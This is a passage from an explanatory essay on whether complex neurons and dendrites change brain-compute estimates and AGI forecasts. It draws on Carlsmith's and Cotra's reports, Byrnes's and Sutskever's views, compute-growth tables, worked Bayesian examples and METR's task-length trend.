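Even if complex neurons matter, their effect on a forecast depends on how much extra computing they require. Forecasters measure computing in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. The most detailed estimate of brain compute, the FLOP per second (FLOP/s) needed to match the brain's processing, is in Carlsmith's (2020) *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*. After consulting more than 30 experts, he thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is enough, "given the right software". He gave less than a 10% chance that more than $10^{21}$ FLOP/s is needed.

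Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a person's life up to the age of 30 takes

$$10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 10^{9}\ \text{s} = 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used this calculation in a 2020 draft report on when AI would transform the world. She estimated that a training run of this size would have cost about $10 million in 2019.

The table illustrates what happens if complex neurons make that figure too low. It compares a lifetime's computing with that of the largest training run for which the research group Epoch AI had published an estimate by September 2025, about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The last column assumes that the computing used in the largest runs grows fivefold every year.

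| Extra computing for complex neurons | FLOP for 30 years of life | Compared with the 2025 run | Years of growth equal to the extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10^{24}$ | 500 times smaller | 0 |
| 1,000 times | $10^{27}$ | 2 times larger | 4.3 |
| 1 million times | $10^{30}$ | 2,000 times larger | 8.6 |

The thousandfold row roughly matches the number of artificial units in Beniaguev and colleagues' copy of a layer 5 cell. The millionfold row reflects the computation needed to run that copy, which Carlsmith estimated at about $10^{10}$ FLOP/s per neuron, or $10^{21}$ FLOP/s for a brain of 100 billion neurons.

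Much of this growth had already happened by September 2025. From then, at fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs would take about five months to reach $10^{27}$ FLOP and a little under five years to reach $10^{30}$. If limits on money or electricity slowed growth to a doubling every year, reaching $10^{30}$ would take 11 years. A thousandfold increase would therefore barely change a forecast made today, but a millionfold increase could delay general AI by years.

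But even the thousandfold row is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that engineers would have to copy each neuron instead of doing the same job in a simpler way. Byrnes compares copying neurons to multiplying two numbers on a laptop by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. A ring of 30 neurons in the brain might produce a rhythm by passing a wave of activity around the ring, while a programmer can produce the same rhythm with a sine function in one line of code.

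Carlsmith gives a similar example for computer chips. Nvidia's V100 has about 20 billion transistors, which switch about a billion times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might count each switch as one operation and conclude that matching the chip takes $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about $10^{14}$, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. He warns that an estimate can also be too low if it relies on a simplified model of the brain that leaves out something necessary.

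Byrnes goes much further in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, concluding that a retail gaming graphics card is probably enough to run general AI at human speed. He argues that the brain stores at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, far fewer than you might expect from its 100 trillion synapses. He calls $10^{14}$ FLOP/s "a very conservative upper bound" on the computing required. A commenter accepted a similar count of synaptic signals but objected that they are very sparse, and that graphics chips run neural circuits in a fundamentally different way from brains.

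People may use more computation per word than language models do. If a person has heard and read 200 million words by adulthood, $10^{24}$ FLOP of brain computation comes to $5 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per word. A model that spends $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP on 100 trillion tokens uses $5 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP per token, a thousand times less. The comparison is inexact because most of the brain's work has nothing to do with language. Still, it fits the idea that people learn from few words partly because they do a lot of processing for each one, which could be true even if their neurons were simple.

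### Why an unknown algorithm matters more

By 2025, companies had already trained models with about 500 times the lifetime compute estimate, and those models still needed far more data than people do. One explanation is that the brain uses much more compute than Carlsmith estimated. A simpler one is that the models learn in a different way, which extra compute doesn't change.

Growth in computing follows a trend, but nobody can predict the date of a discovery by extending a trend. Suppose researchers have the same chance every year of finding the missing method. The table shows the median wait, the time by which they have a 50% chance of having found it.

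| Chance of discovery each year | Median wait |
|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years |
| 10% | 6.6 years |
| 20% | 3.1 years |

Byrnes's three to six years of development would come on top of that. Unless the discovery is close, the wait for it is longer than the five months that a thousandfold increase in computing would have added in 2025. More computing may not shorten the wait much. Sutskever points out that AlexNet's developers used two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer used more than 64. He thinks ideas are now a bottleneck as well as computing.

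Complex neurons might also make the algorithm harder to find, which would be a more serious version of Sutskever's worry. If the algorithm depends on signals inside dendrites, for example, neuroscientists may have to measure those signals in learning animals before anyone can copy it. Marblestone thinks a connectome (a complete wiring diagram of a brain) would greatly speed up the search, but that it would take "a really big push" to produce one for this purpose within ten years.

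Engineers have rarely had to wait for neuroscience. Backpropagation works well in machines although nobody has shown that brains use it, and Marblestone agrees that many of the best theories of the brain came from ideas that had first worked in AI. Researchers could find a better way for machines to learn before they understand dendrites.

### How Carlsmith allowed for learning

Carlsmith's total includes the computing a brain needs to change its connections, which he describes as one of the largest uncertainties in his method. He estimates that between $10^{13}$ and $10^{15}$ signals cross the brain's synapses each second, and he allows between 1 and 100 FLOP of learning for each signal. This gives an upper limit of $10^{17}$ FLOP/s for learning, the same as his upper limit for sending the signals.

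In the report, which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he bases the allowance partly on what known learning rules would cost:

| Learning rule | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Hebbian rules | 3 to 5 FLOP for each change to a synapse |
| Random changes, kept if they bring a reward | Less than twice a network that doesn't learn |
| Gradient descent, as in AI training | About twice a network that doesn't learn |
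| Benna and Fusi's synapses with hidden variables | 2 to 30 times a model with one number per synapse |
| Methods that also use the curvature of the error | Very large, and growing steeply with the size of the network |

The learning rule that relies on random changes takes little compute, but the neuroscientist Blake Richards told Carlsmith that it would need more data than people use. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, thought it very implausible that the brain uses the methods based on curvature.

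Carlsmith also considered speed and energy. Many of the lasting changes in the brain are slow and rare. In one study of adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines appeared or disappeared over two weeks, so even if each change took a lot of computing, the average per second would be small. Ordinary signalling uses more than half of the cortex's energy, leaving less than half for learning and everything else. He treated the energy figure only as a hint, because a process that uses little energy can still take a lot of computing to simulate.

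Carlsmith's figures could be too low. If every synapse needed an update each millisecond, whether or not a signal had arrived, the starting point would be $10^{17}$ to $10^{18}$ FLOP/s. Konrad Kording, another neuroscientist, suggested that the brain might adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses, and it has many more ion channels. Carlsmith said he could imagine raising his estimate if someone showed that simple learning rules cause a specific problem, such as catastrophic forgetting, and that a more complex rule solves it in a way a brain could use. His example is Benna and Fusi's work, but the computation it requires is already within his allowance.

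He refused to raise the figure just because nobody knows how the brain learns, writing that "'we can't rule out X' does not imply 'X should be our best guess.'" He listed dendrites as a possible reason for a higher total, but apart from Beniaguev and colleagues' simulation, he saw little evidence that they change the estimate dramatically.

Carlsmith's figures don't estimate how many examples a brain needs. A learning rule could stay within his compute estimate and still need a lot of data, or exceed it and learn from a single example. He leaves that problem to "the right software", which he says may be very hard to create, and he adds that his figures don't imply that AI as capable as the brain will arrive soon.

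### What the gap reveals about its cause

The size of the data gap is evidence for complex neurons only if the gap would be surprising under the other explanations. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a forecaster initially gives a 10% probability to complex neurons explaining people's advantage, 50% to prior knowledge and experience, and 40% to a better learning method that simple units could also use. She estimates how likely a gap like today's would be under each explanation, multiplies each estimate by that explanation's initial probability, and divides each product by their total, 0.865, to get her updated probabilities.

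| Explanation | Belief before | Chance of seeing the gap | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex neurons | 10% | 0.95 | 0.095 | 11% |
| Prior knowledge and experience | 50% | 0.90 | 0.450 | 52% |
| Better learning method on simple units | 40% | 0.80 | 0.320 | 37% |

Knowing that people learn from less data than AI raises her confidence that complex neurons are the cause by only one percentage point. That gap is almost certain if they are the cause, but nearly as likely if they aren't.

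If the gap had only a 0.1 chance of arising under each rival explanation, the probability of the complex-neuron explanation would rise to 51%. People who disagree should therefore examine how likely the gap is under the rival explanations. If Patel's objections to inherited knowledge and sensory data are right, the gap is more surprising under the explanation based on prior knowledge. But his objections don't affect the explanation that people have a better learning method, which Sutskever himself favours.

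An experiment would be much more informative if the competing explanations predicted different results, as in the comparison of language models with and without dendrites. Suppose the forecaster thinks that if complex neurons are the cause, the dendritic model has only a 30% chance of needing a tenth as many words, because engineers might well copy the wrong feature. If they aren't the cause, she puts the chance at 2%. A success would raise her belief that complex neurons are the cause from 11% to 65%, while a failure would lower it only to 8%. The real causes probably overlap, so these percentages simplify a lot, but they show why one such experiment could be more informative than another measurement of the gap.

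The same forecaster can work out how much neuron complexity should change her forecast. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the gaps will persist, a 50% chance that they matter for general AI if they do, and a 50% chance that no substitute for complex neurons takes less compute if those neurons cause the gaps. With an 11% chance that complex neurons are the cause, the chance that all four conditions hold is about 1.4%. If that would delay general AI by ten years, her average forecast should move later by about seven weeks.

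### What forecasters use instead

Some forecasts have taken sample efficiency into account. Cotra multiplied the lifetime figure by about a thousand to allow for computers being less efficient than brains, partly because AI models already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Her middle estimate for this method was therefore $10^{27}$ FLOP, the same as in the thousandfold row above, although her reasons had nothing to do with dendrites. She gave the method a weight of only 5% in her forecast, partly because companies could already afford training runs nearly that large and hadn't produced anything transformative. Byrnes replied that nobody could have built transformative AI without knowing the algorithm.

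He also rejects the thousandfold allowance. He argues that a brain-like algorithm should need about as much data as a brain, and that because Carlsmith had already converted the brain's work into computer operations, a further allowance for inefficient machines counts the same thing twice.

Among the more recent forecasts, Patel's and the sceptics' depend heavily on sample efficiency, and Marblestone's depends on it only in part. None of them depends on neuron complexity, which Sutskever mentions only as a possible complication.

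Other forecasters extend a measured trend. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks these systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. That length has been doubling every few months. Forecasts based on this trend need no separate figure for sample efficiency, because the trend already reflects the data and computing that companies used to produce it. The learning gaps would matter if they slowed the trend, which might happen when tasks last for months and a model gets a single grade for each attempt. Forecasters who take that possibility seriously should extend their range of dates later, whether the gaps come from neurons, prior knowledge or the learning algorithm.
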